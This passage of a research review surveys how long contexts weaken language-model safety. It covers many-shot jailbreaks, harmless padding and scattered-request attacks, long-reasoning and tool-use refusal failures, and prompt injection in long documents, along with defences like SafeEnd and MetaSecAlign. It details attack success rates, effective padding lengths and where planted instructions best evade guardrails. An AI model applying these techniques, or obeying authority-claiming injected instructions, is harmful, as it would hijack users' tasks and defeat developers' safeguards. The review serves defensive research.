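Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, explain the attack in terms of Bayesian inference, the rule for updating a probability as evidence comes in. They treat a safety-trained model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode. Training makes the harmful mode unlikely but does not eliminate it. Each example of a compliant assistant is more typical of the harmful mode than of the safe one, so it makes the harmful mode more likely.

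Log-odds make the calculation simple. They are the natural logarithm of the probability of the harmful mode divided by that of the safe mode, and zero means even odds. If every example carries the same amount of evidence, then

log-odds after k examples = prior log-odds + k × evidence per example.

Suppose training sets the prior log-odds at −10, about 1 chance in 22,000, and each example adds 0.05. The log-odds then reach zero at 200 examples. The table compares this case with the power law from the earlier example (C = 10, α = 0.5, K = 0), assuming that the harmful mode always complies and the safe mode never does.

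| Examples | Chance of a harmful reply, Bayesian account | Chance of a harmful reply, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 25 | 0.02% | 14% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 37% |
| 200 | 50% | 49% |
| 400 | 99.995% | 61% |

Both curves start near zero and reach roughly even odds at 200 examples. With constant evidence, the model looks safe for the first hundred examples, and then its resistance falls quickly. Under the power law, the first few dozen examples produce much of the effect, and later ones add less and less. The two accounts also imply different benefits from refusal training. Doubling the prior from −10 to −20 in the constant-evidence account doubles the number of examples needed for even odds, from 200 to 400, whereas doubling C in the power law quadruples it.

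The two can be reconciled if later examples provide less evidence than earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues allow for this with a redundancy correction, which subtracts evidence when two examples are similar. Averaging also helps, because a curve averaged over requests with different priors rises more gradually than the curve for any single request.

The paper's own results suggest that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. With text attacks, success against GPT-5.4 rose from 10.8 percent with no examples to 29.2 percent with four and 46.9 percent with twelve. In log-odds, the first four examples added about 1.2 and the next eight only about 0.8. Against Gemini 3.5, success rose from 19.3 percent with no examples to 50.5 percent with twelve, and the corresponding log-odds increases were about 0.9 and 0.5. These conversions are rough because each success rate is an average over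 many requests.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 are the most recent models in any of these experiments, and their developers have since replaced both. The researchers tested them with at most twelve examples, so the results provide little evidence of how such models would respond to hundreds. The attack also altered the text or images of the examples, and stronger alterations raised its success rate, so the number of examples does not fully explain a high rate with twelve.

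The most useful test of the Bayesian account kept the number of examples at eight and varied how many were harmful. Text attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 12.2 percent of the time when two of the eight were harmful, barely above the 10.8 percent with no examples, and 35.7 percent of the time when all eight were harmful. The theory predicts this if harmless examples count as evidence for the safe mode, and the result is difficult to explain by length. Variety also helped the attacker, as in the original experiments. Attacks succeeded 26.2 percent of the time with eight examples from a single category of harm and 41.9 percent of the time with eight examples from eight categories.

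The evidence that the model contains two modes is weaker. The researchers collected internal states from Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of examples and found that two clusters fitted them better than one, three or four. But different prompts could produce different clusters even if the model has no separate safe and harmful modes. The practical predictions do not depend on whether these modes exist. The researchers also saw the same upward trend when they spread the examples over several turns of a conversation, so an agent's own past replies might act as examples too.

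Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, describe the process as temporary fine-tuning instead. They argue that each example changes the model's computation roughly as a small step of training on that example would, but leaves the stored parameters unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, the internal representation of a fixed harmful question moved step by step from the region the models use for harmful prompts to the region for harmless ones. The mathematical argument is a first-order approximation, so it shows how such a drift could arise but doesn't establish that the models work this way. In both this account and the Bayesian one, the effect accumulates because of what the examples contain.

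### Whether the examples have to be harmful

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, argue that context length is the main factor and that harmless or even meaningless text can replace harmful examples. They tested open Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful requests, with up to 128,000 tokens of context. The models refused all 50 requests when no examples came first. GPT-4o judged the replies.

In the first comparison, the same 128,000 tokens held 128 long examples, about 512 medium ones or about 2,048 short ones. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 88, 85 and 80 percent of the requests respectively, so sixteen times as many examples gave the attacker no advantage. This is good evidence that the number of examples doesn't determine compliance. It doesn't show that context length does, because all three versions also contained about the same total amount of harmful text.

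The next experiments replaced the harmful text. The table shows the results for the two models that complied most often with harmful examples at full length.

| Text filling about 128,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-70B complied | Qwen2.5-7B complied |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 85% | 87% |
| Half harmful and half harmless exchanges | 68% | 50% |
| Harmless exchanges | 33% | 71% |
| Exchanges in meaningless dummy Latin | 76% | 10% |
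| Ordinary essays | 15% | 68% |
| Continuous dummy Latin | 95% | 18% |
| No filler | 3% | 10% |

Almost every kind of filler made the models comply more often than no filler. But at this length, harmful exchanges produced more compliance than every alternative in Qwen2.5-7B, and more than all but continuous dummy Latin in Llama-3.1-70B. If length were the main cause, the compliance rates should be much closer together. Instead, the same dummy Latin produced 95 percent compliance in one model and 18 percent in the other.

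The advantage of harmless over harmful text in raising compliance was clearest in much shorter windows. A single harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised Llama-3.1-70B's compliance from 3 to 83 percent, while a single harmful one raised it to 47 percent. With eight exchanges, compliance was 90 percent for harmless text and 4 percent for harmful text. The single exchange was too short for length to plausibly explain its effect.

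Longer text often produced less compliance than shorter text. With ordinary essays as filler, compliance in Llama-3.1-70B reached 91 percent at about 8,000 tokens, then fell to 15 percent at 128,000. In Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked at 44 percent and fell to zero. The researchers also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model whose safety filters they could switch off. When they repeated a single harmless exchange, compliance peaked at 29 percent with two copies and dropped to 3 percent with 512. With harmful examples, they report that compliance typically peaked early, declined, and rebounded near the maximum length.

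The main runs also opened with a hostile instruction, which told the model that its usual restrictions no longer applied. Adding filler moved this instruction further from the request at the end. The model may easily recognise an attack when the two are adjacent, and less easily when some harmless text separates them. At greater distances, the hostile instruction may also lose its influence. The attack's success would then peak and decline as the distance grew, but the experiments did not vary distance and length separately.

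With an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, even harmful examples had little effect until the window was nearly full. With 256 examples, compliance was at most 10 percent in every model. With 512, it rose to 92 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, 78 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and 4 percent in Qwen2.5-72B, and stayed at zero in Llama-3.1-8B. A sudden jump at the end of the supported length could mean that some models stop working properly there, but Kim and colleagues did not report how well the models handled harmless tasks at that length. They ran the filler comparisons only with the hostile instruction, so those results can't show that harmless text weakens refusals by itself. Experiments that pad a plain harmful request test this more directly.

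The harmful examples may also have been unusually weak. In the main runs, Llama-3.1-8B complied with none of the requests when given four or more medium-length harmful examples. Ma and colleagues reached a 45 percent success rate against the same model with the basic attack, and Chen and colleagues report 63.5 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that novelty may explain some of the differences between the studies, since they took most of their examples from public datasets and the original study generated new ones. If a model has already learned to recognise the harmful examples, harmless filler will look strong by comparison.

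Safety training can make harmful examples work against the attacker. Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. Harmful examples increased its compliance, but harmless ones did not. The finished model was more resistant to harmful examples but more susceptible to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. A harmful example may therefore both encourage the model to comply and warn it of an attack, while a harmless example gives no warning.

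The study also found no consistent advantage in using examples from a wide range of topics, unlike the original experiments and Zhang and colleagues. But the topic still made some difference. At full length, Llama-3.1-70B complied with all the requests after examples of criminal activity and with 43 percent after examples of discrimination. Discrimination was also the category whose examples failed on their own against Claude 2.0. This could be a coincidence, but it is another reason to doubt that any text of the right length will work.

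Ma and colleagues likewise found that more examples do not always help. Their basic attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 0.6 percent of 520 requests with no examples, 45.0 percent with 64 and 41.9 percent with 128. The final drop could be partly chance, although success also fell between 64 and 128 examples on a second set of requests. In GLM-4-9B, success was already 34 percent with eight examples and was still about 33 percent with 128. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models may not retain enough of a very long prompt to benefit from all the examples, and that developers may have trained newer models against attacks of particular lengths. Either effect would produce a plateau even if examples act as evidence.

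On balance, content explains more of the basic attack's success than length does. Changing the share or variety of harmful examples changed the success rate even when their number stayed the same, and length alone cannot explain success rates that rise and fall. A long window still matters because it gives the attacker room for more examples. The filler results show a separate weakness, in which harmless text makes a hostile instruction already in the context more effective, sometimes within a few hundred tokens.

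### Defences that add a warning

Some of the most effective defences make the context slightly longer. Anil and colleagues tested two defences that add text to the context, using a 205-example attack that succeeded 61 percent of the time on requests involving deception. Placing examples of refusals before the attack lowered the success rate only to 54 percent, while placing written warnings before and after it lowered the rate to 2 percent. The researchers did not measure whether the warnings made the model refuse harmless requests, and they call for tests of that trade-off.

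The warning after the attack was probably responsible for most of the effect. Ma and colleagues tested a safety reminder at the start of the window, in the system prompt of Llama-3.1-8B. With 64 examples, the reminder reduced the attack's success rate only from 48 to 42 percent, and with 128 examples the rate was slightly higher with the reminder than without it. Refusals at the start left the rate at 48 percent with 64 examples.

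Chen and colleagues tested how the position of an example refusal affects an attack's success. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5 percent of the time without this exchange, 58.0 percent with it at the start of the context, 42.5 percent with it in the middle, and 4.2 percent with it at the end, after the attacker's final request.

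At the end position, SafeEnd also reduced the attack success rate from 39.5 to 3.5 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.2 to 4.5 percent in GPT-4o and from 10.5 to 4.2 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. It remained effective in four models as the number of examples rose from 32 to 256. It is unclear how many examples were used for some of the undefended figures, because the paper gives Llama's 63.5 percent as the result for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another.

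SafeEnd's drawbacks were small. It added about 0.05 seconds to a query with 64 examples and lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by less than one point. The share of harmless requests wrongly refused rose from 9.0 to 9.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B in one test and from 1.6 to 3.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B in another. The main experiments did not include an attacker who knew about the closing refusal and designed the examples to overcome it, so the low success rates may not last once the defence is widely known.

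The theory behind SafeEnd does not fully explain why it works. Chen and colleagues argue that the refusal pulls the representation of the attacker's request back towards the region for harmful prompts. But Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so a refusal after the request can't change how the model has already represented it, only what the model computes next. A simpler explanation is that the model gives particular weight to the most recent example, which now shows an assistant refusing.

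### Defences that retrain the model or select when to intervene

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), the latter of whom also worked on the original study, found that training can flatten the curve after all. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that end with an appropriate reply, ordinary chats and harmless number puzzles. They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the company running the model removes role labels from user input. Attackers then have to invent substitute labels, and half of the attacks in the training data used them.

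With 48 examples, the original model replied appropriately to 56 percent of requests in one set of harmful questions, and the fine-tuned model to 98 percent. In a test that encouraged the model to insult the user, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate replies from 4 to 100 percent. Sanitisation without retraining raised the original model's share to 99 percent on the harmful questions, but only to 27 percent on the insult test. These results come from one of two AI judges, and the other judge's results were similar. Fine-tuning also made the slope much flatter, and on some datasets eliminated it.

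The disagreement with Anil and colleagues may come from the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery credit their use of substitute labels, because without them the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that sanitisation helps partly because an 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to understand unfamiliar labels. The attacks also differed in length. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks containing 8 to 65 examples and tested on up to 48. Anil and colleagues trained on no more than ten examples and tested on up to 30, so only their test required the model to resist attacks longer than those it had learned from.

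For one dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the context window they worked with, but a small part of a current model's window. They suggest that training on longer attacks could solve the problem if it appeared.

Fine-tuning had few side effects. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a new task from examples equally well. The main side effect appeared in long, harmless conversations, where one judge preferred the original model's reply 53 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22 percent. The fine-tuned model's replies were still appropriate but had lost some of the original's explanatory style.

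Under the Bayesian account, harmless examples should act as counter-evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that adding them to every request made models worse at ordinary tasks. Eight extra examples lowered the average benchmark score of Qwen3-VL-30B from 79.1 to 76.8. They therefore built a detector that estimates each input's risk. It leaves low-risk inputs unchanged, has the model refuse high-risk ones, and adds harmless examples only to those in between, immediately before the final request. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this lowered the success rate of text attacks on one benchmark from 53.1 to 24.4 percent, while the model's score on ordinary tasks fell only from 72.1 to 71.5. Attacks still succeeded much more often than with SafeEnd, although the two teams used different models and attacks.

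A developer could also limit the length of the context. Anil and colleagues reject this because it would make the model less useful. A limit would stop an attack that needs 256 examples, but some models fail after far fewer. In the insult test, Ackerman and Panickssery found that four examples made the original Llama-3.1-8B reply inappropriately 42 percent of the time. A window too small to hold four short exchanges would be useless for most work.

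## Experiments that add harmless text before or after a harmful request

In a padding experiment, the researcher records how a model responds to a plain harmful request alone, then surrounds the same request with harmless text and varies the text's amount, kind and position. Unlike Kim and colleagues' fillers, this text is not accompanied by a hostile instruction.

Padding placed before the request separates it from the system prompt and makes the request the last thing the model reads, as when a user asks for something new late in a long session. Padding placed after the request leaves it close to the system prompt but far from the point where the model writes its answer. This resembles a user pasting in a long document after asking a question, or tool results accumulating while an agent works.

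If length itself weakens refusals, the effect should appear with every kind of padding in both places.

### Four agents with up to 800,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (*When Refusals Fail*, 2025) added padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools, such as web search or a social media account, for multi-step jobs like fraud or disinformation. They used the easiest version of each of the benchmark's 44 tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would reflect the padding more than the task's difficulty. A harm score from 0 to 1 measured how much of a harmful task the agent completed, and another model judged whether the agent had refused. They also used harmless tasks to check the agent's competence.

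The researchers tried four kinds of padding: random tokens, passages of fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages on a subject related to the task, and descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. The table shows the main runs, which placed random tokens after the task.

| Model and advertised window | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
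|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million | Fell from about 80% to somewhere between 10% and 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| GPT-5, 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by 10 points |

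The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects a discrepancy in the paper. The abstract reports a fall from about 80 to about 10 percent, but the results section describes the rate at 200,000 tokens as half the original, which would be about 40 percent. Both report a fall, but its size is uncertain.

At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its original value, more because the agent became less capable than because it refused more often. The share of tasks it attempted fell from 95 to 60 percent, which alone would cut the score to about 63 percent of its original value if refused tasks earn nothing. Its performance on harmless tasks also halved. Together, the two changes would cut the harm score to about 32 percent of its original value, close to the observed score. This estimate is rough because an agent that refuses partway through a task can earn some credit.

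Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its performance kept getting worse.

Grok 4 Fast's refusals began to decline after 5,000 tokens of padding, and its performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000. An agent that scores zero on harmless tasks is unlikely to do much harm either, so the dangerous range would be one where refusals have started to fall and the agent still works. In that range, Grok's harm score stayed close to its score without padding, so the lower refusal rate did not clearly lead to more harm. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to becoming more harmful as it refused less. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, its refusals dipped and its harm score rose somewhat, but the score then returned to about where it began.

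Padding also affected when some agents refused. An agent may refuse as soon as it reads the task or only after a few tool calls. For instance, it may run the searches for a disinformation post and then decline to publish it. Late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew as the padding got longer, especially in Grok 4 Fast. An agent that refuses late may already have gathered information or changed something.

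Refusal rates are harder to compare between models than within one model. The researchers used a stronger judge and a stricter definition of refusal for GPT-5, because that model often offered a harmless alternative that the usual judge missed. They also reached three of the four models through an intermediary service, which may have added its own safety filters.

### When related text makes small models comply

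In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that padding made some of the models they tested fulfill more harmful requests. They took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, and added harmless text on a related subject after each one. A small model wrote this text, which was not supposed to contain the answer. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if a classifier judged that the reply fulfilled the request. They also measured the non-refusal rate, which counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase.

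With padding, the attack success rate rose from 23.7 to 58.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7 to 42.5 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose only from 23 to 29 percent, a difference of about five requests out of 80. In Mistral-7B it fell from 58 to 54.5 percent, even though the model refused less often. This suggests that the padding weakened the model's ability to answer about as much as its tendency to refuse.

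Shah and colleagues conclude that context length is a primary cause of weaker safety, even when the text is entirely benign, but their own comparison of different texts counts against this. Random web-page code had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B than related prose of the same length, so the increase in success rate depended heavily on the text's content. The padded prompts also presented the request as a question about the accompanying text, which could make the request look like an ordinary reading task, regardless of the text's length.

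The related text may have worked because it was coherent rather than because of its subject, as web-page code differs from an educational passage in form as well as topic. Hadeliya and colleagues partly separated coherence from subject by testing fiction and encyclopedia passages, which were both coherent, though only the encyclopedia passages were related to the task. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks with fiction than with related text, and the fewest with random tokens or other task descriptions. Harmless text that shares the request's subject is therefore not reliably more dangerous than text that doesn't.

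An attacker using this method does not need an especially long context window. Shah and colleagues calculated how to divide a fixed token budget between longer padding and more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Longer padding may raise p but leaves fewer attempts. The best padding length was about 1,000 tokens for a budget of 10,000, which allows nine attempts, and about 10,000 tokens for a budget of 50,000, which allows five. A limit of 32,000 tokens, which is generous for a free chat account, would not block padding of either length.

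Harmless text can also make models safer. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that harmless example dialogues reduced harmful compliance in two models, did not significantly change it in a third, and slightly increased it in a fourth.

### Newer models and aims they have to infer

Models released in late 2025 mostly resisted explicit harmful requests padded with harmless text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. In one condition, they inserted the whole request at a random place in text from books and ended the prompt with a neutral question about the inserted material. They counted a response as safe unless a judge found that it completely fulfilled the harmful aim.

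The average share of safe responses was 100 percent with no book text, 96 percent with 16,000 tokens and 95 percent with 64,000. Eleven of the 15 models stayed at 96 percent or higher with 64,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash fell the most, to 72 percent with 16,000 tokens and 55 percent with 64,000, so a recent and capable model can still be sensitive to padding.

Some safe responses may have come from models that overlooked the harmful request. When the researchers replaced it with a harmless one, GPT-oss-20b found the harmless request 95 percent of the time without padding and 75 percent of the time at 64,000 tokens. The model's 99 percent safety at 64,000 tokens therefore cannot be due entirely to its judgement.

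The researchers mainly studied harmful aims that are not stated in any single sentence. They divided each request into two to four incomplete pieces, scattered them through the books and asked the same neutral question. To answer it, the model had to collect the pieces and work out what they were for. The table shows the percentage of safe responses, with results for the scattered requests averaged over three ways of dividing them.

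| Model | Explicit request, with 0 / 16,000 / 64,000 tokens of context | Scattered pieces, same lengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 85 / 71 / 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 81 / 60 / 52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 / 96 / 96 | 35 / 15 / 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 / 72 / 55 | 27 / 5 / 6 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100 / 99 / 98 | 91 / 58 / 40 |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 100 / 100 / 100 | 44 / 64 / 60 |
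| Average of all 15 | 100 / 96 / 95 | 55 / 43 / 42 |

Dividing the request lowered average safety by about 44 points before the researchers added any padding. Adding 16,000 tokens of book text lowered it by another 12 points, and increasing the padding to 64,000 tokens lowered it by only one more. Individual models differed widely. GPT-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting less safe as the padding grew, GPT-5.2 partly recovered, and Qwen3-next-80b-thinking was safer with padding than without it.

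Failure to understand the pieces does not explain the unsafe responses. When the researchers divided harmless aims in the same way, the three models they tested reconstructed at least 95 percent of them at every length. But the 44-point gap could have more than one cause. The pieces could contain technical details that helped answer the request, whereas the explicit version contained only the request. A model might just summarise the pieces, and its reply might tell the attacker less that was new.

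Fu and colleagues found little evidence that the position of the pieces in the text mattered. The attack also does not require a full context window, since it often succeeded when the input contained only the pieces and the question. Shortening the context would remove some of the danger in GPT-oss-120b but leave most of it in Gemini 3 Pro.

The newest models in these padding tests are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Gemini 3 models, and their developers have since released several successors. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Splitting a harmful request into pieces scattered through the context exploits this weakness, but OpenAI's comparison doesn't show how either model's safety changes as its context grows.

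### Long reasoning and repeated tool calls

A model can also lengthen its own context by reasoning before it answers. In the same study that measured a weakening refusal signal, Zhao and colleagues first ran a pilot with s1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 100 harmful requests. It complied with 27 percent when they cut its reasoning very short, 51 percent when it reasoned normally and 80 percent when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. They then attacked four commercial models from 2025 by making them reason at length about something harmless, and succeeded 94 to 100 percent of the time. Those rates also reflect careful prompt design, because the researchers revised their prompts in response to each model's replies.

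More reasoning had the opposite effect in the tests with scattered pieces. With 64,000 tokens of context, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses 12 percent of the time at low reasoning effort, 40 percent at medium effort and 63 percent at high effort. The reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggests that more effort helps a model recognise the harmful aim once it has put the pieces together. In tests with 16,000 tokens of context, GPT-oss-20b assembled the aim without recognising it as harmful in 73 percent of cases at low effort and 13 percent at high effort.

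The two results are compatible if the subject of the reasoning matters more than its length. Reasoning about the request gives the model more chances to detect the harm, while reasoning at length about an unrelated problem draws its attention away from the request. Even so, a developer can't rely on the reasoning-effort setting alone. The success rate of Zhao and colleagues' attack against GPT-5-mini showed no steady trend as effort increased. It was 72 percent at minimal effort, 76 percent at low and 68 percent at high.

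Agents lengthen their contexts mainly through tool calls. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful questions about pictures, with and without tools for zooming, labelling objects, reading text and running code. Tools raised the rate at which every model failed to refuse, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The rate rose from 20.8 to 25.5 percent in Claude Opus 4.7, from 27.1 to 31.4 percent in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 14.6 to 16.8 percent in GPT-5.4.

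Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request becomes diluted as tool results accumulate. Among requests that a model had refused when it had no tools, failures were close to zero in runs with no tool calls and became more frequent with one, two, and three or more calls. But the number of calls could instead depend on whether the model is going to help, since a model that is going to help may call several tools and one that is going to refuse has little reason to call another.

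Models failed to refuse 34.2 percent of the time when a fake zoom tool returned the original picture unchanged, and 34.0 percent of the time with a real zoom tool. New information from the tool was therefore not the main problem. The unchanged picture still made the context longer, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of using a tool from the effect of a longer context.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that context length is responsible for the change in refusal. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone instructs the model to use it, and a tool description adds far less text than a long run does. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) similarly attributes the decline in agents' ordinary competence to the number of steps they take rather than the length of their context. A long agent run therefore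 differs from a short chat in at least three ways: the model has tools, takes more steps, and reads more text.

### Where the request should stand

The position of the request matters in both padding studies, but the two seem to support opposite advice. With 20,000 tokens of context, Shah and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often when the harmful request came first. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rates of attack success and non-refusal both fell steadily as they moved the request towards the end. A browser agent built on GPT-4o also complied more often when the goal came before the page content and the record of earlier actions than after them. Shah and colleagues recommend that applications place the user's request last.

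Counting non-refusals is a poor substitute for measuring harm. Qwen2.5-7B refused least often when the harmful request was in the middle of the harmless text, but it also produced the fewest successful answers there, probably because it missed the request.

Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast completed more of the harmful tasks when padding came before the task rather than after it. The effect of placing the task last may depend on what each model does with a request it can read clearly. GPT-4.1-nano refused only about 5 percent of harmful tasks without padding, so reading the task more clearly would mostly help it carry the task out. This explanation fits Grok 4 Fast less well because it refused most tasks, but its performance fell so far with padding after the task that any other layout could easily have scored higher.

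Both groups suggest that training may be responsible. Models usually learn from examples in which a refusal or a completed task follows soon after the request. A long gap is unfamiliar and could make a model worse at both refusing requests and completing tasks. If so, putting the request last should make a model better at refusing requests it recognises as harmful, but also better at carrying out harmful requests it fails to recognise. Developers would need to test both outcomes on their own model.

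An agent cannot easily keep the user's request at the end of its context, because every tool result is added after it, but it can repeat the request. When Takehi and colleagues inserted the original question and picture again just before the final answer, failures to refuse fell in every model they tested, by 7.6 percent on average. The repetition made the context longer, as SafeEnd's closing refusal did in the many-shot experiments, but the models still became safer.

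## Experiments with hostile instructions hidden in long documents and tool results

A planted instruction is usually a tiny part of what an agent reads. For example, twenty words make up 0.2 percent of a 10,000-word paper. The surrounding text could keep the model from acting on the instruction, but it could also keep a defence from detecting it, and both could happen in the same document.

### Papers, CVs, code and email threads

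*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Models were given four tasks: reviewing a research paper, deciding whether a job applicant was qualified, approving or rejecting a code change, and summarising an email thread. GPT-5 wrote 100 documents for each task, and the researchers also collected real ones, such as rejected conference papers and Enron emails. An attack succeeded if the model rated the paper 8 or 9 out of 9, judged the applicant qualified, approved the code or put the attacker's link in its summary.

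The eight main models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest hand-written attack was worded as if it came from someone in authority, such as the conference organisers or a senior engineer. Its success rate was between 68 and 100 percent for every combination of model and task. Against newer models, its average success rate over the four tasks was 61 percent for GPT-5.6 and 98 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. Without an attack, these two models produced the attacker's preferred result in 8 and 10 percent of cases respectively. These results show that a well-written instruction can still work when hidden in a document of this length.

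The wording of the instruction made a large difference in the stronger models, even though only a few sentences in each document changed. GPT-4.1 passed 5 percent of applicants without an attack, 18 percent when the CV contained a plain request to pass the applicant, and 98 percent when the attacker claimed authority in the request. In the email task, the plain request never succeeded against GPT-4.1, while the claim of authority succeeded 68 percent of the time.

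### The same paper at three lengths

To isolate length, Liu and colleagues kept the paper, the attack, the system prompt and the model fixed, and varied how much of the paper the model read. It read the abstract alone, the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper. They ran this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B without a defence and with several defences:

- Sandwiching repeats the user's instruction after the document.
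- SecInfer has the model produce several answers along different lines of reasoning.
- PromptLocate works with a detector called DataSentinel. When DataSentinel flags a document, PromptLocate looks for the hostile passage and removes it, and the model reads what is left.
- MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers fine-tuned to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

| Attack success rate | No defence | Sandwiching | SecInfer | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
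|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 90% | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 93% | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 96% | 91% | 45% | 78% |

Length made little difference to the undefended model, which was hijacked 92 percent of the time when it read only the abstract and 98 percent of the time when it read the longer text. The increase could be chance, since the margin of error with 100 documents is up to about ten points. The rate also had little room to rise above 92 percent, so the comparison cannot show whether length would weaken an undefended model that starts out more resistant.

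MetaSecAlign, by contrast, stopped every attack when given only the abstract, but about one in five when given the full paper. Nearly all the drop came between the partial and the full paper. PromptLocate also got worse, but more gradually. DataSentinel flagged every paper in this task, with or without an attack, so PromptLocate's failures must have come from the step of finding and removing the injected passage.

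The figures for the full paper are uncertain because they match the averages *LongPIBench* reports elsewhere for all four tasks. For paper review alone, another table gives attack success rates of 100 percent without a defence, 56 percent with PromptLocate and 100 percent with MetaSecAlign. If those figures are the right ones here, length weakened the two defences even more.

SecInfer's results complicate the researchers' broader conclusion that benchmarks with short texts overestimate defences. SecInfer kept attack success at or below 1 percent on three such benchmarks, but here it failed on the abstract alone, so length cannot be the reason for that failure. The tasks and the attackers' goals also differ between the benchmarks, which makes comparing their scores weak evidence about length. The comparison within one paper is better evidence, and it shows an effect of length only for PromptLocate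 and MetaSecAlign.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for this effect, but their experiment cannot tell them apart. The extra text may dilute the signal that a defence relies on, or it may change the positions of the trusted and hostile instructions. MetaSecAlign's collapse also fits the earlier suggestion that training on short windows may not carry over to long ones. That collapse occurred in the 8-billion-parameter version, and the 70-billion-parameter version may hold up better. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, also observe that developers designed existing defences for short contexts.

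A defence can make an attack more likely to succeed. On real CVs, the attack succeeded 42 percent of the time without a defence and 100 percent of the time with MetaSecAlign. The researchers do not explain this result, but it is a reason not to assume that safety training is harmless on unfamiliar text.

Sandwiching failed at every length, although repeating the user's question had made models safer in the refusal experiments by Takehi and colleagues. The results may differ because repeating a harmful request gives the model another chance to notice the harm, whereas repeating "review this paper" does not conflict with an instruction to give the paper a 9, so the model can obey both.

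### Position within the document

Liu and colleagues also varied the position of the planted instruction, again with Llama-3.1-8B. They put it in the introduction, methods or conclusion of papers, and in the first line, middle or last line of code.

| Attack success rate | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
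| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

An instruction in the middle worked as well as one at the end, and instructions at the front worked least well in three of the four tasks. *LongGuard* found that guardrail models missed unsafe passages most often in the middle of a long text. If both patterns hold in one application, the middle of a document is the attacker's best position, because the model still obeys an instruction there and the guardrail is least likely to notice it. None of these studies tested a model and a guardrail on the same documents.

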